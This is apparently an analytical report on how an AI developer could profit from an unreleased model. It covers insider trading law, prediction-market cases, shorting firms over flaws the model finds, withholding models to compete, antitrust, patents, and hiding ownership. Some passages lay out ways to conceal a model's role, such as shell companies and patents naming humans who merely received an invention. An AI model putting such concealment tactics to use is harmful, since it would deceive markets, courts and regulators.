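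Under the traditional rule, insiders can't use inside information to trade their own company's shares. Ayres and Bankman note in *Substitutes for Insider Trading* that the company itself counts as an insider, so Anthropic couldn't use its knowledge of an unannounced model to buy its own shares. But a company's plans can also affect its rivals, suppliers and customers, and Ayres and Bankman conclude that a firm may legally use its own information to trade those companies' shares. According to *Trading in Substitute Securities*, the financier Jay Gould did this in the nineteenth century, when he sold Western Union's shares short before competing with it.

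The Supreme Court added a second rule, against misappropriation, in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). A person who secretly trades on confidential information, in breach of a duty to its source, has deceived the source. The rule does little to restrain a developer that trades on its own plans, because the developer is the source. Ayres and Choi (2001), in *Internalizing Outsider Trading*, argue that the law in effect gives the right to trade to whoever produced the information, such as a stock analyst or an industry rival.

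A developer's trades could still be misappropriation if they relied on confidential information, such as a chip maker's news of a product delay or a hedge fund's private prompts that revealed what the fund was about to buy. The developer could also break the law by publishing false claims about a model to move a price. But a truthful announcement that follows a large, secret short position might well be lawful, even if it angered the developer's customers.

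Employees are in a weaker position because the information belongs to their employer. *SEC v. Panuwat* tested how far their duty to the employer extends. In 2016, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. Minutes later, he bought options on shares in Incyte, another drug company, expecting the shares to rise as well. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, called this insider trading even though the secret was about Medivation, not Incyte. Lawyers call the practice shadow trading.

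A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024, and a judge later fined him $321,000, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*. The law firm Patterson Belknap notes that the fine was three times the profit. Much of the case rested on Medivation's policy, which barred employees from using its secrets to trade the securities of "another publicly traded company". The policy listed examples such as competitors and suppliers. Panuwat argued that the list was complete and that Incyte wasn't on it.

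Panuwat appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit heard the case on June 11, 2026. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that one judge called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and its argument "very fuzzy". Another suggested that the verdict could stand if there was any evidence that the two companies were competitors. The court had not ruled when Akin Gump wrote six days after the hearing, and the firm thought a new trial was the most Panuwat was likely to win. If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

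The case makes the wording of an AI developer's trading policy very important. An engineer who shorts a software company before a release is much easier to prosecute if the policy covers other companies' shares. The same reasoning does not cover the developer's own trades, because the policy restricts how staff use the company's information, and the company can decide to use that information itself.

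### Employees' own bets

The documented cases involve individual employees betting on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* relays a report by *Wired* that OpenAI dismissed someone for using its confidential information on markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not disclose the person's name or the trades. The same report describes an analysis that flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, though this does not prove that employees placed those bets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that prediction markets have actively courted people with inside information.

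Prosecutors have gone further against an engineer at Google, which also develops frontier models. In May 2026 they charged Michele Spagnuolo with fraud and money laundering over bets on what people had searched for most in 2025. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he used an alias, risked about $2.75 million in seven weeks and made about $1.2 million. The law firm Debevoise, in *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), calls it the first charge of insider trading on prediction markets against a public company's employee. Spagnuolo has asked the court to dismiss the case and says he was just gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

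The alleged bets did not involve a hidden model, but they illustrate how a single trade can give away a secret. One bet was that the singer D4vd would be the most searched person of the year, when the market-implied probability was near zero, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026).

A company can limit insider trading by making employees schedule their trades in advance. The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO* says that Anthropic has considered requiring this of all employees who sell its shares. Companies usually reserve such plans for top executives and some legal and finance staff. The plans would cover only Anthropic's own shares, so they wouldn't stop an employee from betting against another company, such as IBM.

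### Betting on a hidden flaw

A developer could also profit by using a model to discover something wrong with another company. The closest precedent is from 2016, when the security firm MedSec found weaknesses in pacemakers and other heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Without first telling the manufacturer, MedSec took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specialises in short selling, and agreed to a payment that depended on how well the firm's bet against St. Jude did. Muddy Waters shorted St. Jude's shares and published the allegations on August 25. The shares fell about 5% that day.

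St. Jude denied the claims and sued both firms for defamation. Researchers at the University of Michigan also questioned part of the evidence. But in January 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed vulnerabilities in the equipment that sent data from patients' homes, and St. Jude issued a fix. The regulator knew of no patients harmed through these vulnerabilities.

A developer with a model that was very good at finding flaws could do the same to many companies without mentioning the model. Security firms find serious flaws all the time, so "our researchers found it" would be a believable explanation, at least for the first few. This may also be legal if the developer finds the flaws by examining products it has bought. But breaking into a company's network to read its secrets is a crime, and in *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009) a federal appeals court held that a hacker who gains access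 through deception can also be liable for securities fraud.

Profits per flaw may be modest, partly because investors tend to assume that a company can repair its products. In St. Jude's case, Abbott had also already agreed to buy the company for about $25 billion, which limited how far the shares were likely to fall. The trader needs investors to take the flaw seriously, so Muddy Waters had to publish its allegations and defend them in public. It therefore could not hide the trade or its own role in it.

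A flaw in a currency could be worth far more because the markets are larger. In 1992 George Soros's fund made about $1 billion by betting that Britain could not keep the pound at its fixed exchange rate. That weakness was widely known, and other traders were making the same bet. A weakness in the cryptography that protects a digital currency could stay secret until its discoverer announced it. Bitcoin's price fell sharply in December 2026 after Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. There is no public evidence that either company, or anyone who worked there, bet on the fall. Any such trades would date from the short period between the discovery and the announcement, when few people knew.

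## Could a developer dominate other industries by keeping its best model to itself?

AI developers earn much of their money by charging other companies to build products on their models. A design company, for example, can pay to send requests to Claude from its own software through an API (application programming interface). A developer could instead keep its best model to itself and use it to compete with that company. If the developer were about four months ahead of its rivals, it would usually lose more in sales than it earned this way. But a developer that can't release a model yet loses no sales by using it on its own products.

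### When keeping a model pays

Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, argues that when one firm has an advantage and a second firm gains it too, the two together earn less than the first did alone. A developer that sells access to its best model creates competitors with the same advantage and lets them keep part of the profit.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a developer's best choice depends on the size of its lead. A developer far ahead of its rivals can sell access at a high price, while developers with equal models will have to compete on products. A developer with a narrow lead may do best by keeping its model to itself and building products that others can't, though a narrow lead also leaves little time to build them.

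Keeping the model pays off before the lead ends if:

monthly profit from competing × (lead − months to build) > monthly profit lost on sales × lead + cost of building

Suppose a developer keeps selling its older models, and that releasing its new one would add $1 billion a month in profit. The developer needs three months and $500 million to build a rival product.

| Lead | Monthly profit from competing | Lost sales and building cost | Earned before the lead ends | Net result |
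|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0.3 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.3 billion | −$4.2 billion |
| 12 months | $0.3 billion | $12.5 billion | $2.7 billion | −$9.8 billion |
| 4 months | $2 billion | $4.5 billion | $2 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| 12 months | $2 billion | $12.5 billion | $18 billion | +$5.5 billion |

In the first case, the new business would have to earn the same profit for another 14 months after the lead ended to make up the loss. A longer lead increases the loss if the business earns less each month than the developer gives up in sales. If the business earned a profit of $2 billion a month, the developer would break even with a lead of six and a half months, but over a year that profit would about equal the entire 2025 revenue of Adobe, the largest maker of design software.

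A developer that kept its best model to itself could easily lose more than $1 billion a month in sales. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the company has huge computing commitments to pay for. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users' requests to large reasoning models had tripled in seven months.

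Competition makes it less attractive for a developer to keep its best model to itself. If a rival sells something nearly as good, the developer loses customers, and the companies it hoped to beat in other industries get a strong model anyway. Customers do switch between developers. *Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) describes OpenAI using discounts to win business from Anthropic at companies such as Replit and Rippling.

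If the developer can't release the model yet, perhaps because it is still working on safety, it has no sales to lose. In the table's first case, it would be only $0.2 billion down when the lead ended and would recover that within a month.

In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote that the model Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that Sottiaux said Astra had made staff so productive that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months. This is direct testimony that an unreleased model helped a developer compete, although OpenAI was selling Astra by then, so Sottiaux had reason to praise it.

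A developer also reveals less about a model by using it to build a product than by running the product on it. If the product runs on the model, customers can test the model through it, and rivals may be able to train on its answers. If the model only wrote the software, customers see good software from a company already known for using AI to write code.

### What a model cannot supply quickly

A developer with a better product still needs a way to reach customers. Meta released a frontier model in 2026 but has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell it through, according to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already have many business customers, which gives them a head start in some industries.

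Those customers need help deploying AI. VC Cafe's *From Renting Infrastructure to Selling Solutions* reports that OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, which would add about 150 engineers and deployment specialists to its new deployment company. Customers need security checks, records of what the AI did, and connections to their own data before they can rely on it. Forrester's *Introducing Frontier AI Model Platforms* makes the same point about the large ventures both developers have launched to place engineers with customers.

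A developer may also lack the data an industry relies on. In finance, companies such as LSEG and PitchBook supply data both to AI developers and to the specialist startups competing with them, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026). These suppliers make money whoever wins, so they have little reason to give one developer exclusive rights. Experts' judgement can be just as hard to obtain. The hedge fund Bridgewater trained a freely downloadable model on examples its own experts had labelled, and it analysed documents better than every frontier model Bridgewater tested.

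Getting licences and building factories takes even longer. A bank needs regulators' approval, and most US states allow only lawyers to own law firms. A chip factory takes years to build, however good the design. In *Build Where AI Labs Can't Follow*, Beliūnas (2026) expects AI developers to take over many simple applications but to struggle against companies that handle regulated work and hold their customers' records. These companies also improve whenever a developer sells them a better model, but they would lose that benefit if developers stopped selling their best ones.

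Existing companies also try to keep their customers when AI developers enter their markets. Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday have offered discounts on their AI products, according to The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*. The Information reports that revenue has risen at Rogo and Hebbia, two startups that sell AI tools to banks, despite the threat from Anthropic's finance product.

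A developer could save time by buying a company that already has customers, licences and staff. That would take money and, for a large company, a merger filing. The developer would also have to pay what the business was already worth, so it would gain mainly from the improvements its model could make before others caught up.

### Could AI labour remove these limits?

A sufficiently capable AI could do the work of salespeople, engineers and managers, and could design robots to build factories. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that if AI can do both mental and physical work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy expanded, so the largest economy could pull further and further ahead. To do this alone, it would need more than half of world output, because otherwise the smaller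 economies could trade with one another and grow faster together.

Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research and buying most of the world's AI chips. Before that monopoly ended, it would have to build up more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined.

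The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought originally expected physical capital to double only about once a year after AI could do most human work. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to catch up, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. To catch up within a four-month lead, it would have to double its capital every two weeks.

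Forethought calls the scenario plausible but unlikely. It later judged fast doubling more plausible, because AI might have improved itself far beyond human level before the company began to build. The company would also need $1 trillion of suitable capital to start with, and a government that let it continue.

The argument's weakest assumption may be that one company can keep its technology to itself. Forethought notes that OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. It thinks this is less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company can refuse deals that would help rivals. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that leaks and spying would decline once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the important secrets.

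Most economists don't expect such rapid growth, as Forethought acknowledges. One reason is that even if some tasks improve quickly, others that are essential but hard to improve may limit growth, as Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Suppose 40% of a manufacturer's costs are for design, software and office work, and 60% are for materials, machines and manual labour. If AI made the first group free but each product still required as much of the second, the manufacturer could produce at most 67% more for the same money.

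That would be a large advantage over another manufacturer, but far short of world domination. Robots could remove the bottleneck if they could quickly build more robots, so the disagreement is largely about how soon that will happen. Until then, a developer would probably gain more by working with existing factories than by replacing them. Forethought expects AI companies to supply mental work while firms elsewhere supply the machines and workers. A developer with no close rival could charge a monopoly price for that mental work and take most of the gains without owning a factory.

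### What developers have done

Developers already compete with their customers. The Information wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI had a "long habit" of launching products that competed with startups using its models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's tools for particular industries. Anthropic has said it may compete with such startups "from time to time" in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026).

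The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners a few weeks before launching Claude Design. Anthropic then added so many features that the tool competed directly with theirs. Figma withdrew, and its chief executive, Dylan Field, said Anthropic had been "not consistently candid". In coding, Claude Code overtook Cursor, an Anthropic customer, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot in revenue.

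The Decoder reports that Anthropic also quietly reduced the performance of Claude Fable 5 when customers used it to build their own AI software or hardware. After complaints, Anthropic agreed to tell customers when it served them a weaker model. It said the limits were meant to stop foreign adversaries and rival developers from improving their own technology, but some customers suspected that it wanted to save the best technology for its own products.

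Even limits imposed purely for safety can favour a developer's own products. The Chinese report *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, by 龙, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to weaken their models in the same way for their own applications. It says Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey have started training their own models to reduce their dependence.

Contracts restrict customers further. As of 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms also barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, a restriction that could cover more customers as Anthropic enters more industries. Tunguz (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would cut off Cursor's API access on November 12, after SpaceX bought Cursor. OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract.

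If developers stopped releasing their frontier models, they could still give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Mills reports that some people favour this solution. A customer might buy a finished analysis or a tested molecule but be unable to query the model directly. The developer would keep control of the model and still earn money from it, so it would lose fewer sales than the table shows. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected keeping the best models from the public, telling an interviewer, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

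Amazon is a precedent for a company that competes with businesses that depend on it. It runs an online marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods there itself. Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu studied more than 160,000 of the sellers' products and found that Amazon began selling about 3% of them within ten months, favouring the successful ones. In 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon employees had used private data about individual sellers to develop competing products. Amazon said this would violate its policies. In 2022 it promised the European Commission that it would not compete with sellers using their private data, and the Commission closed its case without a fine.

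A developer can similarly see which uses of its API are growing, which would help it choose what to build. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has misused customers' confidential data for this purpose. The *Journal*'s reporting on Amazon relied heavily on former employees, because sellers could see the company's new products but not how it had chosen them.

### What monopoly law allows

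US law rarely forces a company to sell to its competitors. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals, but allows a monopoly that comes from having a better product.

*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) is the main case in which a refusal to deal was found illegal. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and had long sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. The company ended the joint pass and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up profitable sales to harm its rival and had no good business reason for doing so.

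In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court showed how unusual that case was. A customer of a rival phone company complained that Verizon had given rivals poor access to its network. The Court ruled for Verizon, noting that the company had not previously chosen to sell this access and had not turned down a profitable sale to hurt a rival. The Court also warned that forced sharing could discourage investment and would require judges to set prices and terms.

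A developer that never releases a model is closer to Verizon than to the Aspen company because it has no existing sales to cut off. It can also cite safety, or the risk that rivals will train their own models on its outputs, as a reason for withholding the model. Anyone suing would have to show that the developer has monopoly power too, which is difficult while several developers sell models of similar quality.

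Withdrawing a model already on sale would be riskier, but a developer could still win an antitrust suit. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Microsoft had withdrawn access to Windows features that Novell planned to use in its word processor. A federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft because Novell had not shown that Microsoft gave up short-term profit to exclude it. By that test, a developer is safest when keeping the model to itself immediately increases its profit, as in the last row of the table.

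Other conduct is easier to challenge. The Decoder compares AI developers to Microsoft and Google, which US courts found to be illegal monopolists, but those rulings were based largely on contracts and other conduct that shut out rivals. A dominant developer would take a similar legal risk if it sold its best model only to customers who agreed not to use anyone else's. European law also imposes a wider duty than US law to give rivals access in some cases. An investigation could force a developer to hand over documents about its unreleased models, but customers who don't know a model exists are unlikely to complain about being refused access.

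## Could AI-made inventions be sold without revealing where they came from?

A developer without a factory or sales force can still sell an invention to a company that has both. Suppose an unreleased model designs a better battery material. The developer could patent the material and charge manufacturers to use it. It could keep the recipe as a trade secret, which is valuable information that the law protects as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Or it could give the work to a spinout or subsidiary with its own name and staff.

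| Route | What outsiders can see | How the advantage can end |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | The invention, its human inventors and usually its owner, normally 18 months after filing | Expiry 20 years after filing, or a successful legal challenge |
| Trade secret | Nothing, unless the product gives the invention away | A leak, or discovery by someone else |
| Declared spinout | The company, its backers and its purpose, from the start | As above, since the spinout must patent each invention or keep it secret |

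The developer can normally use any of these routes without revealing the model. Most of them earn money slowly, but a patent filed during a four-month lead can last for almost two decades after the lead ends.

### What a patent makes public

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) normally publishes an application 18 months after the first filing. Applicants who don't seek patents abroad can ask the USPTO to keep the application secret until it grants the patent.

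The patent application doesn't have to explain how the invention was conceived, and under US law, how an invention was made can't count against its patentability. A chemist who found the battery material after ten years of failures could file the same text as one who got it from a model in an afternoon. Readers would learn how to make the material, but not how much work it took to find.

The delay also helps to hide the model. If the developer filed on the day its four-month lead began, the application would become public 14 months after the lead had ended. By then, outsiders would have models just as good, so an impressive battery material would reveal little about the model the developer had kept unreleased.

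The patent would still last more than 18 years. Because US patents generally go to the first inventor to file, a developer could patent inventions that its rivals would have made with their own models a few months later. The USPTO charges a large company about $2,000 to file and examine an ordinary application, so a thousand would cost about $2 million, not counting lawyers' fees. Most patents earn little, though, and a manufacturer may refuse to pay until the owner sues. In 2024 OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively, so people would notice if it filed many lawsuits in its own name.

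### Who counts as the inventor

A US patent application must name the people who made the invention. Stephen Thaler filed two applications, for a flashing light beacon and a drinks container, that named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. According to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), Thaler said that no human met the usual criteria for inventing them. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court that handles patent cases ruled that only a natural person can be an inventor. A developer that admitted its model alone had made an invention would therefore get no patent on it. AI Law Wiki's *Thaler v. Vidal* notes that the case left open how much a human has to contribute.

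The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, that can supply ideas without becoming a co-inventor. A human must still have conceived the invention, which means having a "specific, settled idea" of the solution rather than just a goal or research plan. Examiners must reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor, but they generally presume that the people named are the real inventors.

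An engineer who asks a model for a better battery material has a goal but hasn't conceived an invention. It is less clear whether the engineer becomes an inventor by studying the answer until they can explain every detail. The guidance links conception to the ability to describe an invention precisely, and the engineer can now do that. But someone who learns of a complete invention from another person hasn't invented it, and the guidance doesn't settle whether the same is true of someone who learns of it from a machine.

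Rich and Borella (2025) write that the new guidance leaves the law unchanged but encourages examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document what humans contributed and to avoid naming AI systems in their applications. If ordinary companies follow this advice, an application that doesn't mention AI isn't evidence of a hidden model.

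The developer is more likely to be exposed in court. Inventors must sign a declaration that they believe they are the original inventors, and lying in it deliberately is a crime. A manufacturer sued for infringement could question them under oath and demand their research records, which might include the model's output. If no human had conceived the invention, the patent would be invalid. The developer could avoid this by never suing, but would then find it harder to make anyone pay.

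David Harvey, a mathematician who helped devise the previous fastest method for multiplying very large numbers, examined a faster one that an unreleased OpenAI model had found. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), he writes that he thinks the company's employees mostly do not understand the papers they released. They can publish a theorem without understanding it, but they could not truthfully claim to have conceived an invention they didn't understand.

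### Keeping an invention secret

A trade secret requires no application or named inventor, and has no fixed expiry date. It works best for things outsiders never see, such as a manufacturing process or a faster way of running software. It would protect the battery material poorly if competitors could identify it by buying a battery and analysing it, which is legal.

Google used an AI-made invention for more than a year before disclosing it. In May 2025 its AI division, Google DeepMind, announced AlphaEvolve, a system that had found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres. The method recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. This was ordinary business confidentiality, but it shows that a company can profit from an AI-made invention without outsiders noticing, for longer than an unreleased model typically keeps its lead.

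The law doesn't protect a trade secret from someone who discovers the same thing independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption method now known as RSA. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the method independently in 1977 and later patented it.

A rival with a similar model might catch up in months and could then patent the invention. US law gives an earlier secret user a defence against an infringement claim only if it began using the invention commercially at least a year before the rival filed for the patent or publicly disclosed the invention. A developer that had been using the invention commercially for only four months when its rival filed would not qualify.

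The developer also has limited time to patent a secret process once it starts selling what the process makes. The chemical company Celanese made an artificial sweetener by a secret process and sold it for more than a year before applying to patent the process. In 2024 a federal appeals court held the patents invalid because of those sales.

### The algorithms OpenAI published

Much of the computing behind AI consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that mathematicians had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.371 by 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method from an unreleased model that lowered it to 2.25, and in November it published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

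Lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 would divide the number of operations by 1,000 for grids with 10,000 rows and columns, if both methods had the same fixed overhead. A developer with a practical method that good could train much larger models for the same money. It could run the method in its own data centres, where outsiders could not see it.

The published method offers no such saving. The exponent describes how the work grows as the grids become extremely large, and the method's overhead can outweigh the gain at any size people use. Maier expects the result to make no difference to practical computing.

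The same is true of OpenAI's results on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n operations for n samples. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) describes OpenAI's October improvement as faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense". In November OpenAI proved that the transform can be done in roughly n√(log n) operations. With a million samples, this reduces the factor that multiplies n from about 20 to about 4.5. Even a perfect version would therefore be at most four to five times as fast, before overhead, according to *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026).

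OpenAI thus gave up very little by publishing, and it got a striking advertisement. On October 6 it released 722 papers from the unreleased model (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). The papers formed 372 groups of results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that its aim is to advance human knowledge and that it is working to release the model. It had earlier announced its next major model in a post about ten mathematical advances (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model*).

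The release is good evidence that OpenAI will publish prestigious results, but weak evidence that it would publish an algorithm that halved its computing bill. Each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, so searching for such an algorithm would cost little.

Publication helped outsiders catch up quickly. Maier lists three groups of researchers who re-proved or extended October's matrix result within two months. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) set out an explicit version 25 days after OpenAI's paper. Readers may also find something the developer missed. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), two outside mathematicians noticed that November's matrix paper also solved a problem from the 1970s about the size of computer circuits.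 Rivals could study a published patent application in the same way and patent improvements to the invention.

### Why medicines take years

Medicines can be worth billions of dollars, but a better model can shorten only part of their development. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months from the start of a project to arrive at rentosertib, a drug candidate for a disease that scars the lungs. It chose the molecule in early 2021. More than five years later, in September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval.

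The phase III trial of rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics for 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). It measures how quickly patients lose the ability to breathe out a full lungful of air, and more computing power can't shorten the year this takes. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. If a model had designed rentosertib in an afternoon, patients would get it about 18 months sooner, in a process that takes roughly ten years. A model that was better at predicting which drugs work could save more time by avoiding failed trials.

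Companies also register trials in public databases, so a developer can't keep the drug itself secret. It could still say talented chemists designed the molecule. To be paid sooner, it could sell the molecule to a drug company before the trials, but buyers pay little up front for an unproven one. In 2024 Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic Labs, a London company that designs drugs with AI, $82.5 million up front and up to $2.9 billion more if the work succeeded, so under 3% of the possible total was guaranteed.

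### What a declared spinout can hide

Isomorphic is also the clearest example of an AI developer using a separate company to profit from inventions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, founded it within Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021. It has raised $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Investors knew they were paying for AI, so openness helped Isomorphic raise money years before it had a medicine to sell. When it announced its latest $5 billion, Isomorphic Labs (2026) wrote that its first drugs were still heading towards clinical trials. It had hoped to start those trials by the end of 2025, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026).

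Outsiders know that Isomorphic Labs has an unreleased drug-design system, but not how good it is. In February 2026 the company published test results that it called a glimpse of "a subset" of the system's capabilities. A declared spinout could therefore reveal its owner and purpose while hiding the size of its lead. If the spinout also used a much stronger general model from its parent, outsiders would probably attribute the results to the drug-design system they already knew about. There is no evidence that Isomorphic does this.

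A developer could also own part of its customers' inventions. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that licensing and intellectual-property agreements could let the company share in the value its models create in fields such as drug discovery. She described this as a future business model, but OpenAI's standard terms have given customers the rights to its models' output. If such deals became common, a developer would have an innocent reason to own stakes in many unrelated inventions.

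### Would anyone notice the pattern?

One excellent battery patent would not reveal that an AI developer was behind it. A small company that filed strong applications on batteries, antibiotics and chip cooling within a few months would look much stranger, especially if all the applications named the same few inventors. OpenAI's 372 groups of mathematical results were a similar burst of output, but OpenAI announced them.

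The developer could spread the patent applications among several companies, but the inventors' names would still connect them. Anyone could search for those names and might find that the inventors worked for an AI company. Naming scientists at the other companies instead would hide the connection, but a court could invalidate the patents if those scientists had merely received a finished invention.

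Patent offices are unlikely to notice that inventions in unrelated fields came from the same hidden model. They divide applications among examiners by subject, so an examiner who handles a battery has no reason to look at an antibiotic. Competitors watch filings in their own fields, and commercial databases let anyone group patents by owner or inventor, but no public body is known to search them for signs of a hidden model. Such a search would get harder as more companies used AI to invent things. Because of the 18-month delay before applications are published, it would also usually find the pattern only after the developer's lead had ended.

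### Hiding the owner

A developer could also hold patents through companies that nobody connects with it, as the fictional Omega Team does in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). US patent records usually name an owner, but that owner can be a company whose parent company is unknown. In 2014 the USPTO proposed making patent holders identify whoever ultimately controlled them, but it never adopted the rule.

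US company registers reveal little more. Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, doesn't require companies to name their owners when they form. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, many small companies had to tell the Treasury who ultimately owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there must still report, but they don't have to name owners who are US persons.

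That change probably matters more for an executive acting alone than for an AI developer. The original rules already exempted large companies and their wholly owned subsidiaries. An executive who set up a small private company to hold patents would generally have had to report it, but no longer has to. Investigators could search the Treasury's database, but the public never could.

Other countries reveal more about who owns a company. Britain's public register names those who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes. EU countries also keep registers of owners, but in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that gave the general public access. Banks and tax authorities may know who owns a company even when the public doesn't. Buying an existing company could also require notifying competition authorities.

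Determined researchers can sometimes uncover the owner anyway. In *The Giants Among Us* (2012), Tom Ewing and Robin Feldman used public records to link nearly 1,300 shell companies to Intellectual Ventures, a firm that buys and licenses patents, but they already knew which firm they were investigating. Someone starting with only a few surprising patents would have to look into the named inventors and hope that one had a link to an AI developer.

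## What can a developer tell investors and chip suppliers, and what does it get?

A developer that trades shares or sells inventions can keep its unreleased model secret. But if it wants more money or chips, it may do better to show the model to a few people who can provide them. It then faces a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, but by then they no longer need to pay for it. For example, a developer that let a manufacturer read its recipe for a better battery would have little left to sell.

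A private demonstration partly avoids Arrow's paradox because an investor can watch the model solve hard problems without getting its weights or training methods. The investor still learns that such a model is possible, which rivals would also like to know.

A demonstration can be far more convincing than a record of success. Suppose an investor brings ten problems. The best released model would have a 20% chance of solving each one, and the unreleased model has an 80% chance. Each success multiplies by four the investor's odds that the developer has a better model, and each failure divides them by four. After eight successes and two failures, the odds have risen by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096. An investor who began at odds of 1 to 1,000 would now put them at about 4 to 1. By comparison, an observer of the imaginary fund's monthly results needed about twelve years to reach even odds.

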